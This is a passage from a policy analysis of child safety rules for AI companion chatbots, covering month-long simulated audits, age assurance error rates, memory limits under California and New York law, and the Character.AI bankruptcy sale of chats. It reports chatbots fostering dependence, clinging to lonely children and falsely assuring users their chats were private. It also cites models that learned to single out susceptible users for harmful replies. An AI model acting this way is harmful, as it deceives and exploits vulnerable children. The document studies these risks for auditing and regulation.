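By day 30, the retained share was 47% across all six models, ranging from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. So in just over half the trials, a test on the first day alone would have overstated how well the chatbot did over the month. The average curve fell by only 1.4 percentage points after day 20. At seven exchanges a day, the user and chatbot had completed 140 exchanges by then, which Shen and colleagues regard as the minimum for a stable estimate. Since the simulation updates the user's state only once a day, it cannot show whether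 140 exchanges in one weekend would give an equally stable estimate.

Short tests overstated safety most for adolescents. The adolescents' curve averaged 51.3, compared with 54.5 for ages 7 to 13, 55.3 for ages 3 to 6 and 56.1 for adults. Shen and colleagues suggest that teenagers confide more and test boundaries more subtly as a relationship develops.

GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored worse with moderately vulnerable personas than with highly vulnerable ones, and all six models handled intimacy worst with the moderately vulnerable teenager. Obvious distress may trigger safeguards that hints of distress do not. The girl who talks to Rowan only hints, so she might not trigger them.

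Emotional dependence was one of the weakest areas, with an average score of 2.78, but the weakness mostly showed early. This fits the high failure rate Mock and colleagues found within 20 exchanges, and suggests that short tests can catch some of the behaviour that makes children dependent, even if the dependence takes months to develop.

### How much of the decline is noise

The retained share is seriously flawed because it would fall even if a chatbot's behaviour never changed. Suppose that each day, regardless of its earlier scores, a chatbot has a 20% chance of scoring 2, a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 20% chance of scoring 4. A trial that starts with a 4 will almost certainly fall below its first day, while one that starts with a 2 never can. Over many such trials, the retained share would be 72% on day two, 54% on day 20 and just under 54% on day 30.

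A more uneven mix of scores would lower the share further. If 40% of days scored 4, 30% scored 3, 20% scored 2 and 10% scored 1, the share would end at about 46%, almost exactly what Shen and colleagues found. Both invented mixes average 3, close to the average in the simulation. The measure could also explain the levelling-off around day 20. In that case, a one-day test would be unreliable, but it would rate an agent too harshly nearly as often as too leniently.

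The average score for each day would show whether the chatbots got worse, but the researchers' curves show the retained share instead. The retained share is also a poor way to rank models, because an auditor who used it would prefer GPT-4o even though GPT-5 had the best average score of the six. GPT-5 had the second-lowest retained share, partly because a model that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

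The evidence for differences between age groups is weaker still. Each group had 108 trials, with a single run for each combination of model, persona and dimension, so chance could easily produce a gap of five points. The groups were also played by different models and talked to different products. Llama-4-Maverick played the teenagers, while GPT-4o played the youngest children and the adults. The teenagers talked to an emotional-support character called Sister Lucy, and the 7- to 13-year-olds to a study aid. The result for teenagers may therefore reflect the model that played them or the product they used, rather than their age.

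The finding on intimacy is more convincing because it held for all six models. But only one character represented moderate vulnerability on that dimension, and that character may just have been harder to handle. Repeating the simulation with several characters at each level would settle this with fairly little effort.

### Models that play children and models that judge

A simulated child may also be a poor stand-in for a real one. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared 2,359 Norwegian pupils with models told to answer reading questions like a fifth-grader. The pupils got 69% right, and the models got 96% to 98%. More capable models were less realistic. Limiting how much of the text a model could retain narrowed the gap.

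Earlier conversation can make a simulated child more likely to show knowledge it should not have. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils who were meant to keep particular misunderstandings while a teacher questioned them. When the researchers replayed moments at which a pupil had shown too much knowledge, most models slipped more often when given the earlier conversation than when given the question alone. In this study more capable models generally slipped less, so it is unclear whether better models will simulate children more accurately. A simulated nine-year-old who understands persuasion like an adult would be a poor test of whether a chatbot exploits real children of that age.

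Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on practical tasks. The simulated users were overly cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with real people. A simulated girl might readily agree to talk to her mother when a real girl would change the subject. In Mock and colleagues' study, clinicians rated most of the simulated teenagers they saw as realistic, but no teenagers checked them.

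A model scored the episodes in Shen and colleagues' simulation, so its judgment also needs checking. Three experts rescored 100 of the episodes without seeing the model's scores. The model agreed well with their consensus, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement supports the model's scores for individual episodes, but not the claim that one reply caused trouble days later.

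Experts also do not always agree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings by three psychiatrists of 360 AI replies about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on what they were rating, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, because they had different views of good care. One psychiatrist might want a chatbot to send a distressed user to a professional at once, while another might want it to keep the user talking first. A regulator that specifies a scoring model is therefore also choosing between these views, and should publish the criteria.

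### What a good score says about real users

None of these simulations measures harm to a child. Shen and colleagues score the chatbot's replies and use another model to raise or lower the simulated child's loneliness. Nobody has shown that real children do worse with a chatbot that scores 2 than with one that scores 3. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates prolonged conversations with 42 vulnerable users, also leaves the comparison with real people to future work.

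Counting flagged messages can lead an auditor to worry most about the users who are doing best. In Deng and colleagues' study of role-play companions, moderation software flagged 24% of the healthiest users' exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, but only 6% to 11% of those of the three more distressed groups. The users whose depressive symptoms rose again after the week of use were in one of the distressed groups. That group had only ten people, so the rise is uncertain, and all of them were adults.

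The simulated month also used models that companies have since replaced. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce, leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. They may have improved less on gradual harm. In tests by the company Mpathic, leading chatbots still struggled with risks that were subtle or unfolded over long conversations, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

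### What an auditor could certify today

According to the text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law requires an auditor to report whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply, and to describe how the operator tested its safeguards. The auditor doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is harmless. The lead auditor may have to certify the results under penalty of perjury, depending on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect. A careful auditor could certify some statements about Rowan but not others.

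| Statement | Could an auditor certify it today? |
|---|---|
| Memory and notifications are off unless a parent turns them on | Yes, using test accounts |
| The chatbot rarely claims to be human or in love with the child | Yes, for the version tested and within a stated margin of error |
| Its replies do not get worse over a month | Only for simulated children |
| Children do not become dependent on it over several months | No |

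The more conversations an auditor runs, the rarer the failures it can rule out. If 3,000 independent conversations produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, at least for users like the simulated ones. KORA runs four conversations per risk on each app, which is enough to expose a common problem but not to rule out a rare one. The auditor must also simulate susceptible users, because the models in Williams and colleagues' study behaved well with almost everyone else.

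Auditors could test the effect of memory without simulating a whole relationship. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes saving an agent's memory at different points and putting the same questions to each saved copy. An auditor could load Rowan with its notes from weeks one, three and six, have the same girl say goodbye each time, and see whether the replies become clingier. Repeating each goodbye a few hundred times would separate a real change from noise. In California, such a test would matter mainly for children whose parents have turned memory on, but those are the children whose chatbots can learn the most about them.

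The law gives regulators some leverage to demand tests like this. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain in its risk assessment why it did nothing more. The lack of a public benchmark covering six months would be a weak justification for a company that could run a longer test itself.

Even a good audit goes out of date quickly. Liao and colleagues point out that companion apps and their models change without public version numbers. California requires a new audit before a substantial modification only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. If that assessment misses gradual harm, the audit that might have found it may never happen.

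### The data operators would have to supply

Auditors in California can see all documentation they reasonably need, but the law does not guarantee that the most useful records exist. The only conversations it expressly requires operators to preserve are those that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The gradual pattern in the girl's case would be in ordinary chats about French, lunch and a party.

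To find harm that builds up slowly, an auditor would need records that follow each child over months, identified by a code instead of a name. The records should show how often the chatbot wrote first, how it replied when the child wanted to leave, how late at night they talked, and whether the child mentioned friends less over time. Because averages can hide harm to a few children, the auditor would have to look separately at those whose use rose fastest and those who mentioned loneliness early on.

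Operators still cannot tell from usage records whether a child is becoming dependent or simply enjoys a story. To find out, they would have to ask a sample of children, with consent, a few standard questions about loneliness, friends and reliance on the chatbot. They would need to do this when a child joins, again after some months, and once more after the child stops using the chatbot, since some harm may show only after use ends.

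Operators could then check whether the simulations predict how real children fare. They often test a new model or feature on a random subset of their users. An auditor could score the old and new versions with simulated children, then compare those scores with how the real children who used each version were doing three months later. If, in several such comparisons, the version with the worse score also left more children lonely or dependent, regulators could reasonably set a pass mark. Without that evidence, a pass mark would be a guess about which scores indicate harm.

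## Can a service tell a child from an adult?

Rules that protect children from chatbots work only if the operator knows which users are children or treats everyone as a child. Rowan's operator could find out that the girl who practises French is twelve by asking every user for a passport. Estimating age from a selfie or from the chats requires less of users, but it produces many mistakes near the legal age limits.

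### Six methods and what they reveal

| Method | What the user provides | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth or a tick in a box | The operator gets an age that may be false |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | The checking company sees the name, face and date of birth, and the operator may get only the result |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | The checking company sees the face, unless the software runs on the user's own device |
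| Prediction from behaviour | Nothing extra | The operator analyses its users' chats and habits |
| Device or app-store signal | An age entered when someone sets up the device | The maker of the operating system knows the age, and apps get an age range |
| Cryptographic proof | A digital credential from an organisation that has already checked the user's age | The operator learns only that the user is over the limit |

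Self-declaration stops only children who are honest about their age. A document check is much harder to fool, especially if the checking company compares the document with a live selfie, as the contractor Persona does for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI therefore never receives the document, but a date of birth is still more than it needs. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that when OpenAI announced these checks, it called them "a privacy compromise for adults" and a worthwhile one.

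A cryptographic proof can show that a user is an adult without revealing even the date of birth. An organisation that knows the user's age, such as a government or a bank, puts a digitally signed credential on the user's phone. When a chatbot service requests proof of age, the phone computes a proof that the credential is genuine and that the date of birth on it is at least 18 years ago. The operator can check this proof without seeing the credential. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn which services the user visits, and two services can't tell that they are dealing with the same person. But users still need a document or an account to get the credential. The proof also doesn't show who is typing, so a child who knows the passcode to her mother's phone might pass.

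### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation uses software trained on photos of people whose ages are known. It doesn't need to identify anyone, and some versions keep the picture on the phone. The Australian government funded a trial of age checks that included about 28,000 tests of facial estimation, mostly on school students. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports how often the software accepted people as 16 or over.

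| True age | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

These figures cover six providers. The testers left out two others because they performed consistently badly, so a service that chose its provider carelessly could get worse results. At the 13-year limit, 63% of twelve-year-olds passed as 13 or over, so the girl who talks to Rowan probably would have too.

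The trial's written conclusions are sometimes more favourable than its figures. The text states that 11- and 12-year-olds "are reliably rejected by the 13+ gate", although 47% of the 11-year-olds passed it. The text also gives wrongful rejection rates at the 16-year limit of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but the accompanying table gives 13.9% and 8.7%. The government announced in *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* that the trial had found the technology "effective". In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, called the similar claim that age checks are "private, efficient and effective" an aspiration rather than a fact. The table supports this criticism for facial estimation near an age limit.

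The testers recommend using a buffer instead of treating an age estimate as an exact limit. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks 21 or over, reject anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for other evidence. This works better for adults than for teenagers, because a service with a limit of 16 would have to send most 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check, and many of them have no driving licence or bank account to prove their age.

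The best measurements of a buffer's effects come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested algorithms on about eleven million official photos and have updated the results several times. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. On photos taken in immigration offices, the best algorithm by this measure judged 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, and the worst judged 52% to be. The table shows these two algorithms and one from Yoti, a British age-checking company.

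| Algorithm | 17-year-olds judged 25 or over | 20-year-olds judged 25 or over | 17-year-olds judged 28 or over | 20-year-olds judged 28 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 10% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 24% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 52% | 72% | 26% | 45% |

A service that accepted only people whom Idemia's algorithm estimated to be at least 25 would let through one 17-year-old in 50. It would also have to ask nine in ten 20-year-olds for other proof of age. Raising the threshold to 28 would keep out most of the remaining 17-year-olds, but nearly every 20-year-old would then need other proof.

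Error rates also differ between groups. Yoti's algorithm judged 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia to be 25 or over, compared with 2% of boys born there. For East Africa, the figures were 11% and 1%. Most of the other algorithms also overestimated girls' ages more often than boys', so girls would more often lose protections meant for children. In the Australian trial, some systems were less accurate for non-white users and, near the age limits, for women and girls. The training data included few Indigenous Australians.

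Hanaoka and colleagues used standardised office photos for these comparisons. Most algorithms did worse on webcam pictures taken at the border, and a selfie in a dark bedroom may be harder still. But developers keep improving their software, and Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports newer entries from Yoti and the Swiss company Privately.

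### Guessing age from conversations

ChatGPT predicts age from how people use it. OpenAI says the signals include the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to a version for teenagers, which restricts romantic role play, for example. An adult can reverse this with a selfie or an identity document. Unlike a check at sign-up, prediction can catch a child months after she lied about her birthday, but it has much less data to use when an account is new.

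According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder in March 2026, OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If both figures are right, the system was treating about 12 million minors as adults. These errors mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely.

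The 12% figure is hard to judge without knowing how old the missed minors were, because mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult does less harm than mistaking a 12-year-old for one. The report also gives no rate for adults mistaken for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and did not want to prove their age to leave it. OpenAI has had time to improve the system since, and it was already trying harder than the four companion apps in which eSafety found no meaningful age checks.

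Predicting age from chats conflicts with children's privacy, because the operator has to profile every user, including the children it wants to protect. The details that suggest a user is twelve, such as talk of a new school and long sessions after homework, can also suggest she is lonely. A label such as "probably a minor" might also help a model pick out users to exploit, as Williams and colleagues' models did. An operator could reduce the danger by running the prediction in a separate program that stores only the result, and by never training the chatbot to keep flagged users talking.

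The new laws don't settle how far this profiling may go. Adam's Law restricts how operators may use a child's personal information, but it lets them use it to comply with the law, which presumably includes finding out a user's age. A court might apply New York's clause on personal matters from earlier sessions to an age predictor that uses last week's chats, or it might treat the predictor as separate from the chatbot.

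### One million accounts

Even a fairly accurate age estimator makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. If its estimator misses one minor in ten and mistakes one adult in twenty for a minor, it treats 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. It flags 135,000 accounts as belonging to minors, and a third of those belong to adults.

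The operator can shift the balance by changing the level of confidence required to flag an account. The rates below are also invented, but they change as real ones do.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults misjudged | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
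| Strict | 2% | 20% | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting protects 20,000 more minors but mistakes 36,000 more adults for minors, or about two adults for each additional minor protected. Moving to the strict setting protects only 8,000 more minors and misjudges another 135,000 adults, or about 17 for each additional minor.

The smaller the share of minors on a service, the more adults it also wrongly flags for each minor it finds. If only 2% of the accounts belonged to minors, the middle setting would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so almost three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

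Most services let adults appeal, which corrects some errors and adds others. If two-thirds of the 45,000 misjudged adults proved their age, 15,000 would remain in the children's version because they had no document or didn't want to show one. If one in twenty of the 90,000 correctly flagged minors got through the appeal with a parent's help or document, another 4,500 minors would be using the adult version.

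### Ways round a check, and what can leak

Accuracy tests mostly measure errors made when nobody is trying to fool the check, but many children will try to pass as adults. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or make-up. The Australian trial found that vendors were working on defences against fake images, including deepfakes and video fed directly into the software. Most children won't need fake images, because an older brother can look into the camera for them. A check at sign-up also doesn't show who uses the account afterwards. Predicting age from behaviour might reveal a child later, for example if the chats turned to seventh-grade homework.

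Checking more often would catch some of this, but it would also create more records that can leak. The Discord leak came from a breach at a customer-service contractor that handled appeals about users' ages, so using an outside company does not remove the risk. But it can keep users' identities separate from their conversations, so that a thief who stole documents from the age-check company would learn who had taken the check but not what they had said in their chats. If names and chats were stored in the same database, a thief could use them to blackmail people.

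The harm from a breach also depends on how long a company keeps the pictures. If a contractor checked 10,000 people a day and deleted their documents after a week, a single breach could expose the documents of about 70,000 people. Deleting each document right after the check would leave very few to steal. If the user's own phone estimated their age from their face, the company would have no pictures to steal.

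### Which mistakes the laws accept

From January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires whoever sets up an account on a phone or computer to state the main user's age, according to the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). The operating system then sends apps that user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. An adult or a parent is supposed to enter the age, but nobody has to prove it. Devices already in use must have this age prompt by July 2027.

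This requires very little of adults and doesn't circulate documents. It will work well for children whose parents set up their phones truthfully, but will fail for a child who set up her own phone as an adult's or who borrows her father's tablet. The law creates no liability for what happens on shared devices, and app developers who comply in good faith are not liable for a false signal. The 2025 version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), treated a developer that had received a signal as knowing the user's age wherever the user accessed the service. The amended version ties this knowledge more closely to the account and the device.

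A developer must disregard the signal if it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the age is wrong. A parent's statement about a child's account counts, but it is unclear whether an age prediction based on chats does. In the example above, a flag is right only two times in three at the middle setting, which hardly seems convincing, but nearly nine times in ten at the lenient setting. The rule could discourage companies from predicting users' ages, since a company that never does so will rarely have information that contradicts the signal.

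Adam's Law builds on this system. Chatbot operators can use the signal or, where it can't establish the user's age, follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong explain that this standard will matter mainly for people who use a chatbot in a web browser. The state's draft rules, due to become final by the end of 2026, accept facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration. So if the girl's phone wrongly signals that she is an adult, Rowan's operator can generally rely on that signal in the app, but might have to scan her face if she opened the website on a computer. Colorado also requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI, and its draft rules appear to accept much the same methods.

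The operator's other choice is to apply the children's protections to all users. It then doesn't need to check anyone's age, and no child is missed. But according to the text on GovBuddy, the operator must keep the limits on memory, notifications and time for each user unless it actually knows that the user is not a child. So an adult who wants the chatbot to remember earlier conversations would still have to show their age.

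New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption to California's device signal. It keeps the restricted features off until the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. Until the attorney general's detailed rules take effect, operators must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention, and may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor.

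Operators in New York must also offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Adults without papers could still be shut out, because a company could offer only two document checks as long as one of them hid the user's name from it. Operators must delete information collected for the check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. Persona's seven-day retention period looks too long under this rule, and OpenAI might have to stop keeping the date of birth.

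| Design | Minors it treats as adults | Adults it treats as minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, device signal | Those whose device gives a false age | Few |
| California, protections for everyone | Almost none | All, unless they show their age to change the default settings |
| New York | Those who pass a check by error or trickery | All who have not passed a check |
| GUARD Act | Those who use an adult's ID or account | All who have not passed a check, who lose companions altogether |
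| State laws that depend on what the operator knows | Many of those who lie | Few |

### What would show whether the errors are tolerable

How well California's device signal works depends on how many children's devices send the wrong age. Researchers could measure this by asking a random sample of families for a child's date of birth and then reading the signal on the devices the child uses. If one device in twenty were wrong, the state would have a cheap system that spares adults an identity check, but if four in ten were wrong, as could easily happen if children set up their own phones, operators would need to do more than trust the signal. The sample should include families in which the parents don't speak English or rarely use computers, since they may be the most likely to let a child set up a device.

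How many adults start an age check and give up, and why, matters more for New York. Adults who want a companion but have no ID, or whose faces the software misjudges, lose a good deal when they give up, while those who don't want a flattering chatbot lose nothing. Operators could count these cases without storing anyone's documents, and the attorney general could require them to publish the numbers. A court weighing the burden on adults could also use the numbers.

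Operators that predict age from chats should let outsiders test the system on accounts whose owners' ages are known, and publish both kinds of error for each year of age and for different groups. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because in the example of a million accounts, a program that called every user an adult would be right 90% of the time but would identify no children.

The tolerable error rate also depends on what the children's version is like. An adult who gets a version of Rowan that doesn't cling or flatter may barely notice, so an operator could reasonably choose the strict setting and accept 17 misjudged adults for each extra child. The same ratio would be much harder to defend if misjudged adults lost a companion they had talked to for two years, or had to upload a passport to get it back.

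## Should the agent remember the child, and who may hold the record?

A chatbot that remembers what a child said on earlier days can use it to keep her talking, but it can also detect that she is getting worse. A chatbot that starts afresh each day can do neither. Rowan's note that the girl eats lunch alone gave it an opening line for the next session. If later notes recorded a missed party and several bad nights, a school counsellor who read all three would want to see her.

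OpenAI's software allegedly flagged more and more of Adam Raine's messages over several months, an increase nobody could have seen in a single conversation. But the conversations continued even though OpenAI had the record, so memory protects a child only if somebody acts on it.

Protecting a child often takes much less information than exploiting one. A dated count of flagged messages would have shown the rise, but it would do little to help a model charm a lonely boy. To keep him talking, the model needs details such as his brother's name. A slower decline is harder to detect this way because it shows in ordinary details that a chatbot can also exploit, such as a friend the child no longer mentions.

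### What the two laws let a chatbot remember

New York's clause, as published by the New York State Senate, covers information about a user's mental or physical health or well-being, and "matters personal to the user". A chatbot may not use such information if it acquired it from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, and parents cannot waive the rule. If the girl mentions her lunch at four o'clock, closes the app and reopens it at five, Rowan must not mention the lunch.

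The clause does not stop the operator from storing the information, so Rowan's operator could keep every word for years. It also covers only what the chatbot learned from the user, so a father who told the operator about his daughter's eating disorder could apparently have the chatbot take it into account. The vaguest part is "matters personal to the user". A court would probably not consider it personal that the girl mixes up two French tenses, which a tutor needs to remember, but it might consider it personal that she cried over a test.

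California's rule applies to conversations on any subject. Adam's Law, in the text on GovBuddy, defines persistent conversational memory as the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". This memory stays off unless a parent with a linked account turns it on. The definition excludes information necessary to keep the child safe, identify the user, or apply preferences such as educational settings. So Rowan probably wouldn't need to ask the girl's parents before remembering that she is in her second year of French.

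Once a parent turns memory on, however, California law does not limit the subjects it may cover. The girl's mother might turn it on to help with vocabulary, not realising that Rowan would also remember the lunches. Separate switches for schoolwork and personal matters would solve this, and the law allows operators to offer them.

The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their old conversations so they can resume them later, as long as it doesn't use the conversations to build a lasting profile. It can apparently also leave memory on by default if it has effective safeguards. These could include preventing memory from recalling or extending earlier talk on subjects the operator considers risky for children, or using controls backed by research, such as a limit on the length of conversations. The drafting is awkward because the same paragraph requires operators to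 disable memory for every child, but the passage about older teenagers would have little purpose if memory always had to be off by default.

### Self-harm on Monday, a bridge on Thursday

Suppose a fourteen-year-old tells an agent on Monday that she has been hurting herself. On Thursday, in a new session, she asks how to get to the bridge outside town. That question alone could come from a child who likes taking photographs, but after Monday's message somebody should find out whether she is safe.

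| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| May the chatbot use Monday's message on Thursday? | No, on the plain wording | Yes, as far as her safety requires |
| May it ask on Thursday how she is feeling? | Doubtful, if she has not raised her feelings | Yes |
| Must the operator connect the two messages? | No express duty | No express duty |
| May a parent turn on fuller memory? | No | Yes |

New York's clause has no exception for safety. Monday's message concerns her mental health and comes from a previous session, so the chatbot would have to treat the question about the bridge as if it had never received that message. Asking how she feels could break another clause, which bans unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user.

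An operator would have two arguments for using Monday's message anyway. First, the new law expressly leaves in force New York's 2025 law, which requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. A court could read the two laws together and allow a crisis system to use earlier messages. Second, the clause covers only features that use the information during an interaction, so a separate program might be allowed to compare the two messages afterwards and alert a human reviewer. This second argument fails once the comparison changes what the chatbot writes to her.

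New York's attorney general seems very unlikely to sue a company because its chatbot remembered a child's self-harm and sent her to a helpline, but the company's lawyers have to advise on the law's text, and each violation can cost $25,000. The attorney general could remove much of the doubt by issuing guidance on crisis responses before the law takes effect on 1 January. Without guidance, a cautious operator might show a helpline number to every child who asks about a bridge. That would need no memory, but children who keep seeing the number when they ask harmless questions will soon ignore it.

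California law allows a chatbot to connect a child's messages from different days but does not require the operator to build a system that does so. The operator must alert a linked parent or offer a quick route to a helpline only when it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. If it chooses to alert the parent, it must tell the child, and it must not alert a parent when doing so could put the child in serious danger. An operator that never compares Monday's messages with Thursday's may never make that determination, so the law gives companies some reason not to compare them.

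A company might also use the safety exemption as a loophole, arguing that it needs a detailed emotional profile of every child to protect them. It could meet the real need by keeping a separate safety record that the model writing the replies cannot read. On Thursday, the system holding that record would tell the model only to check whether the girl is safe and offer help. The chatbot could then respond to the danger without being able to tell her that it remembers what she said on Monday and is the only one who knows.

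### Training on what the child wrote

An operator could obey both memory rules and still use the girl's conversations to train the next version of Rowan. New York's memory clause probably doesn't cover this, because training happens between conversations. Her messages would slightly change the new model's weights, but the model would not look them up when it talked to her. A prosecutor could not easily prove that this amounts to using information about her, unless the model repeated something only she had written. The attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, but the memory clause does not make it unlawful to obtain the chats.

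California comes closer to covering training in a different provision, which lets an operator use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law. Rowan's operator would say that training maintains the service. A regulator could answer that Rowan taught French competently before it had the girl's chats. The regulator has the better argument if the company trains the model to hold children's attention, but the company does if it trains a detector for self-harm. A company could also remove names and other identifying details and argue that the data is no longer personal.

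Banning all use of children's chats in training would leave part of the problem unsolved, because a model can learn clingy behavior toward lonely users from adults' conversations and then repeat it with a child. Williams and colleagues' models learned to identify users who would reward harmful replies, even though the models had no memory between sessions.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The memory laws are much less specific about what happens to stored conversations when a company fails. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets an insolvent American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

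Forty attorneys general intervened almost at once, pointing to 2.1 million American accounts "declared under 18" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office then asked for a privacy ombudsman, calling the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. But a child would be far more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy, and when users asked it whether anyone would share their conversations, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

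On 14 November the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Two days later it signed a contract that required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI made promises in this contract about users' consent and age checks, but these would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer promised nothing about privacy after that.

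A larger group of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected on 20 November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says that each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address, and that some are conversations with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data. The records also include risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. A company may need such scores to protect a child in danger, but a buyer could use them to identify the most vulnerable users.

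The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. In the last week of November, Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid on the condition that the company name the backer, and the company identified it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. That is the latest known ruling on the sale.

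Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai stated that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. A day later, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) still described the minors' chats as part of the disputed transfer. The company's statement deserves more weight because it describes the terms of its own deal, but it becomes binding only if the court's order or the final contract includes it. The judge will hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

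If the exclusion holds, the attorneys general will get the most important thing they asked for. But the exclusion may miss children who claimed to be adults when they signed up. If one in twenty of the other roughly 19 million accounts belonged to one of these children, the buyer would still receive the chats of nearly a million children. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether Character.AI will delete the minors' records or keep them out of the sale.

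The judge has considerable power to impose further conditions. If selling personal data would break a bankrupt company's own privacy policy, American law allows the sale only after an ombudsman has had the chance to advise the court and the judge has found that no one has shown the sale would violate other laws. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the attorneys general argue state law forbids this sale. Lucy Thomson, whose appointment as ombudsman appeared on the docket on 18 November, can recommend limits but not impose them.

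Congress created this procedure after the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid the bankrupt company $50,000 to destroy the list. Destroying Character.AI's chats would cost creditors far more, because the buyer wants to keep the app running and adult users may want their characters back. The judge could reconcile these interests by requiring the buyer to delete the chats of anyone who does not agree to the transfer within a few months.

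### Why thirteen matters, and what Italy did about Replika

The main US federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, protects only children under 13. It requires services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting their personal information, and it lets parents see the data and have it deleted. It covers services directed at children, and other services only if they actually know that a user is under 13. Since April 2026, services have also had to get separate consent before giving a child's data to another company to train AI, and they cannot keep the data indefinitely.

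COPPA would protect the twelve-year-old who talks to Rowan if Rowan's operator knew her age, but not if she had entered a false birthday on a general-audience service. It would not protect anything she wrote after turning 13. The attorneys general cite the law against the Character.AI sale, but it probably covers few of the 2.1 million declared minors, because the company required users to be at least 13. Sewell Setzer was already too old for COPPA to cover him when he started using the app.

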